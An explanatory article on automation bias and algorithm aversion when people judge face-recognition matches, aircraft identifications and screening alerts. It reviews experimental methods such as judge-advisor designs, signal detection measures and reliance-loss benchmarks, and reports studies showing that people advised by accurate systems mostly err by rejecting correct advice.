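# Automation Bias and Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Identification and Surveillance Tasks

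## What counts as relying too much or too little on AI when identifying someone or something?

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two ways of misusing advice from a machine. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants, while algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice although the evidence favours following it. In most experiments, the first appears as accepting wrong advice and the second as refusing correct advice. Psychologists gave them these names after studying simulated flights and forecasting tasks. Both now matter to border guards, police officers, air-defence crews, baggage screeners, radiologists and anyone else who has to say who or what is in an image after software has offered an answer.

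A police officer stands on a shopping street near a van with a camera on its roof. A screen shows two photographs labelled "match", one that the camera took a few seconds ago and one from a list of wanted people. The officer has to decide whether both show the same person and, if so, whether to stop the passer-by. This is routine in parts of England and Wales, where POST, the UK Parliament's science office, counted 13 of 43 police forces using such cameras as of March 2026. The British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes the same sequence and relies on the officer's check to make wrongful arrests far less likely. How much the check helps depends on how the officer uses the label.

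### Four outcomes

The label is either right or wrong, and the officer either accepts it or rejects it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sorted answers in this way in an experiment on aircraft identification with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Applied to the officer on the street, their scheme looks like this:

| | The officer accepts the match | The officer rejects the match |
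|---|---|---|
| **The label is right** | Correct use: police stop the wanted person | Algorithm aversion: the wanted person walks on |
| **The label is wrong** | Automation bias: police stop a stranger | Correct rejection: the stranger walks on |

Computer scientists often call the two errors "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". They call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and warn against treating agreement or trust as a measure of reliance. Agreement with the software is poor evidence of reliance because an officer who had already decided that the faces were the same would have said so without the label. Trust is an attitude, and people can follow a system even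 if they have a low opinion of it.

A harder problem is that the table sorts outcomes, while the definitions concern what the evidence warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias relative to the algorithm's reliability. If a label is right 99 times in 100 and nobody could tell the two photographs apart by eye, accepting the label is sensible. An officer who always does so will still occasionally stop the wrong person, so one bad stop does not prove bias. Kahn and her co-authors dealt with this by counting only the easier trials, in which respondents could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

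A person who turns down correct advice may distrust algorithms or may simply feel sure of a first answer, and Kahn and colleagues concede that they could not separate these motives with their design. Experimenters therefore use "algorithm aversion" to describe what someone did, whatever the reason.

### Acting on a wrong alert, and missing what the software missed

Automation bias comes in two forms. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka says people make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Stopping a stranger because of a wrong match is a commission error. Officers make an omission error if they let a wanted man walk past because the camera failed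 to flag him, when they would otherwise have been watching faces.

One of Skitka's experiments measured both. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenter had told them that the aid could err and that the gauges were always accurate.

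In the same experiment, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A group can therefore make many errors of automation bias and still outperform people working alone. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, which is a good reason to measure people's behaviour rather than infer reliance from their opinions.

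Omission errors fit awkwardly into the four-outcome table because the officer has received no advice to accept, unless silence counts as advice that nothing is there. Experiments that show participants an answer on every trial, such as the West Point study, cannot capture omission errors. Much of what follows about automation bias is in practice about commission errors.

### Similarity scores, thresholds and face searches

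*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes how face-recognition software produces its advice. The software turns each face image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, then compares two templates and computes a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator chose in advance, the software declares a match. Each algorithm has its own scale, so a score of 0.64 does not mean the same thing in every product, nor does it mean there is a 64 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person.

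A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, in which the system calls images of two different people a match, but it also lets more wanted people through without an alert. The officer therefore has fewer wrong matches to accept (commission errors), and the risk shifts towards overlooking wanted people the system did not flag (omission errors).

The simplest use is one-to-one verification, as at an automated passport gate, where software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and a border officer may review the result. The human task is face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. According to Edakoth and her co-authors, modern systems can keep false positives below one in a million comparisons while missing fewer than 1 per cent of true matches, on images typical of government use.

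One-to-many search is harder because every extra face on the list adds another chance of a false positive. If the false positive rate is one in a million per comparison, checking one passer-by against 10,000 faces gives about a one in a hundred chance of a false positive. That would be useless on a busy street, so searches need higher thresholds than one-to-one checks for the same level of security, as Edakoth and colleagues note.

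British police run such searches in three ways. One is the operator-initiated search, in which an officer photographs someone who is unable or unwilling to give a name, and a phone app compares the picture with a list of known people. Another is the retrospective search, in which investigators submit an image from, say, a doorbell camera, and the software returns a list of the most similar custody photographs. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. British forces run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Independent testers found that the software located the right person in 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database. The figure does not cover searches for people who are not in the database,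 when the software can still return a list of lookalikes and the correct response is to reject them all.

The third way is to run the software live on cameras in a public place. Thousands of people walk past, hardly any of them are on the watchlist, and officers see only the few the software flags. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that in six hours on Ilford High Street in January 2026, the cameras saw an estimated 18,285 faces. With a watchlist of 16,843 people and a minimum threshold of 0.64, the software produced 12 alerts. The force recorded all 12 as true, and seven led to arrests.

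That session involved some 308 million comparisons, so an error rate of one in a million would have produced about 300 false alerts. The government's guide reports a much lower rate from laboratory tests, at worst one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000. At that rate, officers at Ilford would have expected roughly five false alerts, but they encountered none.

### Aircraft, X-rays and camera feeds

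Friend-or-foe identification means deciding whether an aircraft, vehicle or ship is friendly, hostile or civilian. The operator often has minutes or less to decide and may never see the object, only a symbol on a display with a label assigned by software. Military history includes examples of both too much and too little reliance on such systems. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification functions contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, encouraged by an organisational habit of deferring to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the West Point study, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that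 identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats Patriot as a case of bias towards the system and AEGIS as a case of bias towards the human.

In monitoring work, a baggage screener, radiologist or control-room guard searches a long run of images for something rare instead of comparing a pair, and software marks the places to check. If it marks a harmless object, the person may wrongly accept the mark, which is a commission error. Unmarked images are a greater worry, because the person may search them less carefully than they would have without the software. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and novices monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students were in much the same position, since they were also busy with a joystick.

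### Where the terms came from

Mosier and Skitka brought the term "automation bias" into use in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying. In a 1996 chapter, they described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut people take instead of checking carefully for themselves.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies using forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do on their course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had already seen it make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

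This does not show a general dislike of algorithms, though later authors often cite it as proof of one. Logg, Minson and Moore pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. They also objected to making people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, because people discount advice from almost anyone. They instead kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, read that an algorithm or a group of other people had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. On average, those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 30 per cent for those who believed it came from people.

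Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when people believe it comes from an algorithm. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, but it need not be an error. The stranger weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost exactly right, and even the people who favoured the algorithm would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

### Why the two errors are not opposite ends of one scale

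Relying too much and relying too little on AI are opposite ends of a single scale for an officer who never looks at the photographs. If he accepts 70 per cent of all labels at random, he accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 30 per cent of the right ones. If he becomes warier and accepts only 40 per cent, he accepts 40 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 60 per cent of the right ones. Any reduction in his automation bias therefore increases his algorithm aversion by the same amount.

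An officer who does look can make fewer errors of both kinds than either version of her colleague. She might, for example, accept 90 per cent of the right labels and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The two rates are calculated from separate trials, those where the advice was right and those where it was wrong, so one rate doesn't mathematically determine the other. They are linked only to the extent that a person can't tell good advice from bad. Researchers can measure the ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) separately from a general leaning towards one answer (criterion).

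By the same reasoning, a person can rely on AI both too much and too little. Kahn and colleagues write that high automation bias necessarily means low algorithm aversion, though not the reverse. That seems too strong, because a conscientious officer could accept most wrong matches if they were convincing lookalikes, and reject many right ones if they rested on custody photographs taken ten years earlier, before the person grew a beard. The data from Kahn and colleagues fit a looser link, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians but rejected right advice about as often.

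For this reason, some researchers now report two separate scores. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses one measure for cases in which a person starts out right and receives wrong advice, and another for cases in which the person starts out wrong and receives right advice. Telling people to "be more sceptical" could improve the first score but worsen the second, whereas better photographs might improve both.

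## How do experiments separate over-reliance from rejection?

To score over-reliance and rejection separately, researchers need to know whether the advice was right on each trial and what the person would have answered without it. They choose the advice, so they know whether it was right. The unaided answer is harder to establish, because nobody can judge the same pair of faces for the first time both with and without the label "match". Experimental designs differ mainly in how they estimate that answer.

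### Answering before and after the advice

To separate over-reliance from rejection, experiments usually ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), long used it to study advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments, and Horowitz and Kahn used it in their aircraft survey.

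Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, applied it to faces. Their 129 participants saw 78 pairs of photographs, each for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether it showed one person or two and how sure they were. They then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and answered again.

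With only two possible answers, a trial reveals reliance only if the first answer and the advice differ. Four outcomes remain, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* condenses them into two scores:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

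Someone who always made the right choice would score 1 on both measures, but real scores can differ widely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. It estimated that people switched to correct advice in only 34 per cent of the cases where it contradicted them and resisted wrong advice in 80 per cent, so their errors came mostly from rejecting good advice.

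Someone who has answered "different" before seeing the advice may defend that answer, whereas an officer looking at a live alert sees "match" before forming any view. The procedure may therefore understate how readily people follow a label at work. Hua's participants also had to weigh the advice against their memory of the faces, because the photographs were not shown again.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) used a method that avoids committing participants to a first answer before they see the AI's. In one part of their experiment with 227 radiologists, each participant read the same X-rays with and without AI predictions, at least two weeks apart so that memories could fade. In another part, radiologists gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The researchers found no evidence that the order of the readings affected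 diagnostic quality, which is some reassurance about this simpler procedure. With the two-week method, a radiologist may read an X-ray differently the second time for reasons unrelated to AI, and that change would look like a response to the advice.

### Showing the advice with the images

Other experimenters show the advice and the images together, as most working systems do. They don't get an answer from before each person saw the advice, so they have to compare either groups of people or the same images under different labels.

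In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked them to rate each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. A control group saw only the faces. Everyone else saw each pair with a label, either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. The researchers printed two versions of the labeled booklet with the labels swapped, so any difference between the versions in the answers to a given pair had to come from the label.

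Volunteers judged 25 per cent of non-matching pairs to be the same person when the pairs were labelled "same person", and 17 per cent when they were labelled "different people", compared with 19 per cent in the control group. For matching pairs, the figures were 72 per cent with the "same person" label, 66 per cent with the "different people" label and 70 per cent in the control group. These are net effects, so they don't show which volunteers changed their minds, or whether a few reacted against the labels while more followed them.

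Without the control group, the eight-point gap could come from either label. Edakoth and colleagues showed none of their 801 reviewers any advice, so their study measures how well people can spot the software's mistakes by eye. That is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure how people would respond to a label.

### Changing only the source or the stated accuracy

Howard and his co-authors also told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. Compared with the "different people" label, the "same person" label raised wrong acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers thought it came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they thought it came from a person. People in this experiment were following labels in general, but without the second group it would have been easy to report the whole effect as automation bias.

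Comparing sources in this way reveals a preference, such as algorithm appreciation, but that preference need not be an error. It also seems to vary with the procedure. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, note that most judge-advisor experiments find either algorithm appreciation or no difference between sources. They suspected that participants rarely learned that the algorithm was good but imperfect, so they ran an experiment designed to supply that information and bring out aversion. They observed appreciation again. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, had found aversion when people chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

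A related design keeps the advice the same but varies what experimenters tell people about its accuracy. One group might hear that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and another that it is right 70 per cent of the time, although both receive the same answers. Any difference in how often the groups follow the aid must then come from the description. However, it is hard to call either group's behaviour an error. If the true figure is 70 per cent, people who believed the higher one will follow too much advice by the experimenter's standard, but they acted sensibly on what they knew. The design therefore shows well that descriptions influence people, but it provides only weak evidence that people are biased.

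### Two advisers who disagree

Participants may also receive advice from more than one source, as in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which paired an AI recommendation with a second opinion from human peers. In the strictest version of this design, the two advisers disagree and the participant must choose between them. If both advisers have the same record and stated skill, consistently choosing the AI is strong evidence of a preference for it.

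Having participants choose between a human and an AI adviser is less informative about over-reliance. When a question has two possible answers and the advisers disagree, one of them is right. A participant who sides with a mistaken AI has therefore also rejected a correct human, and the experimenter can't tell whether they trusted the AI too much or the human too little. Participants who can see the images may also side with whichever adviser agrees with them. To rule that out, experimenters still need to record each participant's answer before showing the advice.

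### Separating a person's leaning from their skill

People who see a "match" label tend to call more pairs "same", so they correctly identify more matching pairs but also wrongly accept more non-matching ones. These effects can cancel out, so overall accuracy may barely change even when the mix of errors changes a lot.

Signal detection theory is a standard way of separating the two. It assumes that every pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" whenever the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Matching pairs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from matching and non-matching pairs overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of pair. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

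Both can be calculated from two percentages. The hit rate is the share of matching pairs that a person calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the person calls "same":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 80 per cent gives 0.84 and 20 per cent gives −0.84.

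Suppose a reviewer working alone has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Then d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and c is 0, so the reviewer leans neither way. When the same reviewer sees pairs labelled "match", hits rise to 90 per cent and false alarms to 33 per cent. The z values are now 1.28 and −0.44, so d′ is about 1.72 and c is about −0.42. The label has made the reviewer more inclined to answer "same" but has barely changed their ability to discriminate. Better photographs would have a different effect, as the last row of the table shows.

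| | Hits | False alarms | Correct, if half the pairs match | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| "Match" label | 90% | 33% | 78.5% | 1.72 | −0.42 |
| Better photographs, no label | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

The volunteers in the booklet experiment behaved much like the reviewer in the first two rows. Their criterion was 0.05 with the "same person" label and 0.27 with the "different people" label, a difference too large to put down to chance. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same person" label, 1.38 with the "different people" label and 1.39 without labels. Howard and colleagues concluded, contrary to what earlier researchers had suggested, that labels do not distract people from the faces, because distraction would have reduced sensitivity. The margins of error are wide enough that the "same person" label may still have reduced sensitivity slightly.

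In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the advice had any effect.

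Published values of c can't be compared directly unless the studies define a hit the same way. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, count a correct "same" as a hit, but other researchers count a correct "different", which reverses the sign of c. Berger and colleagues apply the formulas to the advice instead of the faces, so following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. Their pooled rates of 34 and 20 per cent correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they leaned towards rejecting advice.

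### When should a person defer?

None of these measures establishes how much reliance would have been right. To determine that, researchers need a benchmark, which is the result a sensible person could have achieved with the same information.

Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a person is right 80 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. In 100 trials with two possible answers, both are right in 76 and both are wrong in 1. Only the aid is right in 19 and only the person is right in 4, so the aid is right in about 83 per cent of their 23 disagreements. A person who has no further information about a particular disagreement should therefore defer. Someone who always deferred would be right in 95 trials and would accept the aid's mistakes in the other 5.

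Most people do not defer that often, and Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy that results. It adds the share of trials in which the person and the aid are both right, the share in which the person rightly switches to the aid's answer, and the share in which the person rightly resists it. If the person in this example behaved like their participants, switching to right advice 34 per cent of the time and resisting wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, they would get 76 + 6.5 + 3.2, or about 86 answers in 100, correct. That is six more than they would get alone and nine fewer than if they always deferred.

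Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because people and software often find the same faces difficult, but it makes little difference to the conclusion here. If the aid is 95 per cent accurate and the person 80 per cent, the aid is right in at least 80 per cent of disagreements however their errors overlap. The more they overlap, the stronger the case for deferring to the aid.

Information about the particular case can change whether a person should defer to the aid. Suppose the person is right 97 per cent of the time when answering "definitely different". If the aid is still 95 per cent accurate on those pairs, it is right in only about 37 per cent of the cases where it contradicts the person, so the person should keep the first answer. People whose confidence tracks their accuracy do well to defer when they are unsure and keep their own answer when they are sure.

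The reviewer's criterion should also be compared with the best possible one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how common each kind of case is and how serious each error is. If "match" labels are right 95 per cent of the time and both errors are equally serious, the best criterion for the reviewer in the table, whose unaided d′ is 1.68, is −ln(19)/1.68, or about −1.75. The reviewer would then accept more than 99 per cent of the right labels and about 82 per cent of the wrong ones, and be correct 95.5 per cent of the time. The actual shift to −0.42 leaves the reviewer correct only 89 per cent of the time, so by this standard the reviewer relies on the labels too little, even though the shift looks like automation bias.

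Whether the shift counts as over-reliance depends heavily on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly stopping a stranger were 19 times as bad as missing a wanted person, the best criterion would return to 0, and the same shift would be too much reliance.

### Formal measures of appropriate reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a general measure. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always keeping the person's own answer. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.

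For simplicity, assume that the photographs in the 100 trials contain enough detail to settle every disagreement. The baseline is then 95 and the benchmark is 99, because the reviewer and the aid are both wrong on one trial. The reviewer accepts the aid's answer in 13 of the 23 disagreements, 11 times when it is right and twice when it is wrong, and so scores 89. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 13 answers would choose 13 right ones and score 93. The reviewer therefore loses 6 points by accepting too few answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The reviewer loses the other 4 points by accepting two wrong answers instead of two right ones, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark to compare experiments that are scored differently.

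This reviewer would do better by following the aid more often, but simple error rates make over-reliance look like the bigger problem. The reviewer accepted 50 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, and rejected 42 per cent of the right advice that contradicted a wrong first answer.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so urging those participants to be more sceptical would have done little good.

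A benchmark is fair only if it uses only information the person had. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this a condition of any definition of appropriate reliance. The condition is hard to meet because the benchmark's ideal decision-maker usually knows exactly how often the AI and the human are right in each kind of case, and participants rarely do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that even a rational person who is unsure of an AI's quality will struggle to find a rule for using its advice that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it. Some of the gap between participants and the benchmark may therefore reflect missing information rather than bias.

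Agarwal and his co-authors estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI's prediction relative to their own reading. In their terms, automation bias means giving the AI too much weight, and automation neglect means giving it too little. This definition fits unwarranted reliance better than counting how many of the AI's mistakes people accept.

On average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. According to Agarwal and colleagues, underweighting alone would still leave people better off with AI than without it, but this double counting can make their diagnoses worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that, for an ideal decision-maker, AI advice is worth less the more it overlaps with what the person already knows.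 So even when participants use advice well, an experiment can find little benefit because the AI had little to add.

### Where measurements go wrong

The switching rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish correct switches from mistaken ones. In the 100 trials above, two reviewers might each switch to the aid's answer in 10 of the 23 disagreements. If the first switches only when the aid is right, the final score is 90. If the second switches six times when the aid is right and four times when it is wrong, the score is 82. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported switching, and eight reported agreement with the AI, which also counts trials where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

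Even a measure of appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines trials with right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results do not show that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

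A separate problem arises when experimenters make the advice wrong half the time. Howard's booklets did this by swapping the labels, so every pair carried a right label in one version and a wrong one in the other. This isolates the influence of a label efficiently, but the labels contain no information. Following them cannot help on average, and the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a system that is nearly always right. Mueller and colleagues add that real software tends to fail on pairs that people also find hard, a pattern that randomly assigned labels do not reproduce.

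A realistic aid creates the opposite difficulty, because an accurate aid makes few mistakes to study. Hua and colleagues used a simulated system that was right on 92.3 per cent of trials, as participants knew. It gave six wrong answers in 78 trials, two for each viewing time. The averages across 129 participants are still informative, but one person's rate of following wrong advice at a given viewing time can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

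The formula for d′ also fails at such extreme rates, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent. Researchers therefore adjust the rates slightly. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of trials, while Mueller and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. With 16 trials and no false alarms, the two methods give nearly the same z values, −1.89 and −1.86. With two trials they give −0.97 and −0.67, so the choice of correction would noticeably change the person's apparent skill.

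The proportion of non-matching pairs also affects the results. Most face-matching experiments use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, but far fewer than half of travellers carry someone else's passport. In earlier work that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed about a quarter of non-matching pairs when these made up half of the trials, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. A strong leaning towards "same" is also more reasonable when nine pairs in ten match, so researchers can't judge a criterion without knowing how many pairs match.

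Mueller's team showed participants 160 pairs, only 16 of them non-matching, along with the genuine output of a modern system. The system got every pair right, so the experiment could measure how often people rejected good advice but not how often they accepted bad advice. To observe both errors, researchers have to include mistakes that the best systems rarely make, or run far more trials.

Finally, in face matching, as in the cadet study, what looks like distrust of algorithms may only be confidence in a first answer. Howard and his co-authors found that 73 per cent of volunteers asked whether they trusted themselves to identify a person said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those asked about a computer. Such confidence is sometimes justified, since the participants who did best with an aid in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tended to be accurate without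 one.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) records confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, which helps identify people who were already sure of their answers. A comparison group that receives the same advice from a person helps more. If its members keep their answers as often as those advised by an algorithm, people are discounting advice in general, and the result is no evidence that they dislike algorithms.

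## What do people do with face-recognition advice that is sometimes wrong?

People advised by an accurate face-recognition system are usually more accurate than they were alone, but less accurate than the system. They follow some of its wrong answers and reject many of its right ones. Because an accurate system gives few wrong answers, most of the lost accuracy comes from rejecting right ones.

### A label changes how much similarity people ask for

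The booklet experiment by Howard and colleagues shows the effect of a label in its simplest form. The 376 volunteers had just tested other biometric equipment in Maryland, and they had no time limit for judging the 12 pairs. The researchers had used a commercial algorithm to pick pairs that were hard to judge. They excluded 33 volunteers who misjudged photographs of celebrities, since they had probably misunderstood the task or weren't trying.

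Because the labels shifted the volunteers' criterion, ratings on the seven-point scale averaged 0.39 of a step higher with a "same person" label than with a "different people" label. The effect was strongest around the middle of the scale, where Howard and colleagues put it at a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". A label is therefore most likely to change the final answer when the viewer is undecided. The shift was similar for volunteers of different ages, genders and races.

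Of the volunteers asked about other people, 18 per cent said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about a computer. Yet labels from people and computers had about the same effect.

### Better than alone, worse than the system

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested advice that was mostly far more reliable than the booklet labels, which were right only half the time. Across five online experiments, 608 people judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 pairs, half of them matching. For the second set, most participants saw a line such as "Computer says: same" with each pair, while control groups still had no help. In four of the experiments, participants knew exactly how accurate the system was. They were told to give their own answer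 and to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

The advice came from a real face-recognition system. The system got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers reversed its answer on some of them. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs whose scores were closest to the system's threshold, where a genuine mistake would be most likely.

| Advice | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | System alone |
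|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Label and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Label, accuracy known | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Label, accuracy not known | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Poor system, accuracy known | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
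| Poor system, accuracy not known | 49 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |

Every group with an accurate system gained 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points, which closed only a third to a half of the gap between people's own accuracy and the system's. Practice does not explain the improvement, because the five control groups scored 74.9 to 77.8 per cent in the first half and 75.1 to 76.9 per cent in the second.

The rest of the gap came from people rejecting correct labels, as the first row shows. The average person in that group scored 83.5 per cent, which is about 14 mistakes on 84 pairs. Only two labels were wrong, so at least 12 of those mistakes came from rejecting a correct label. Judging by their scores in the first half, these people would have made about 20 mistakes on the 82 correctly labelled pairs without help. The labels prevented only about a third of those 20, close to the 34 per cent that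 Berger and colleagues estimated for other tasks.

Wrong labels also misled the same group. When the system labeled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by 14.8 points from its level without labels, compared with 2.6 points in the control group. When it labeled a matching pair as different people, accuracy fell by 5.0 points, while the control group's rose by 5.2. Relative to the control group, the wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 10 to 12 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four pairs of faces.

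Rejecting correct labels lowered a person's total accuracy by about 14 points, while catching both wrong labels could have raised it by at most 2.4. Automation bias could still matter at least as much in practice, because wrongly accepting one impostor may do more harm than questioning a dozen genuine travellers.

### Mistakes that should have been easy to catch

A common reason for keeping a person in charge is that software sometimes makes mistakes a human would notice at once. Carragher and Hancock tested this in their last experiment. They gave one group a system that was wrong on eight of the 84 pairs. At least 89 per cent of earlier participants had judged each of those eight correctly without help. They predicted that this group would outperform the system.

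Someone who followed the 76 correct labels, and judged the eight easy pairs with wrong labels as well as people normally do, would have scored over 99 per cent. The group averaged 82.9 per cent, below the system's 90.5. The group became less accurate on the easy pairs when the label was wrong, while the control group's accuracy on them hardly changed. People in the group also rejected correct labels on other pairs. The average person made 14 mistakes, and at most eight could have come from accepting wrong labels, so at least six came from rejecting correct ones.

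A second group used a system that was wrong on hard pairs instead, and improved by about the same amount. Wrong labels hurt performance more on hard pairs than on easy ones, and right labels also helped more on hard pairs, so people seem to rely more on the advice when they find the faces difficult. This is sensible, but the system's obvious mistakes still misled them.

However, people did not accept every answer the system gave. A system that was right 54.8 per cent of the time left their accuracy almost unchanged, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. Adopting its answer on a random quarter of trials would have lowered their accuracy by about five points. They may still have followed it when they were guessing, which would have lowered their accuracy very little. Both groups scored well above the poor system but no better than they had alone, so outperforming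 a system is an achievement only if the system is more accurate than the person.

### Why do people overrule a system that is usually right?

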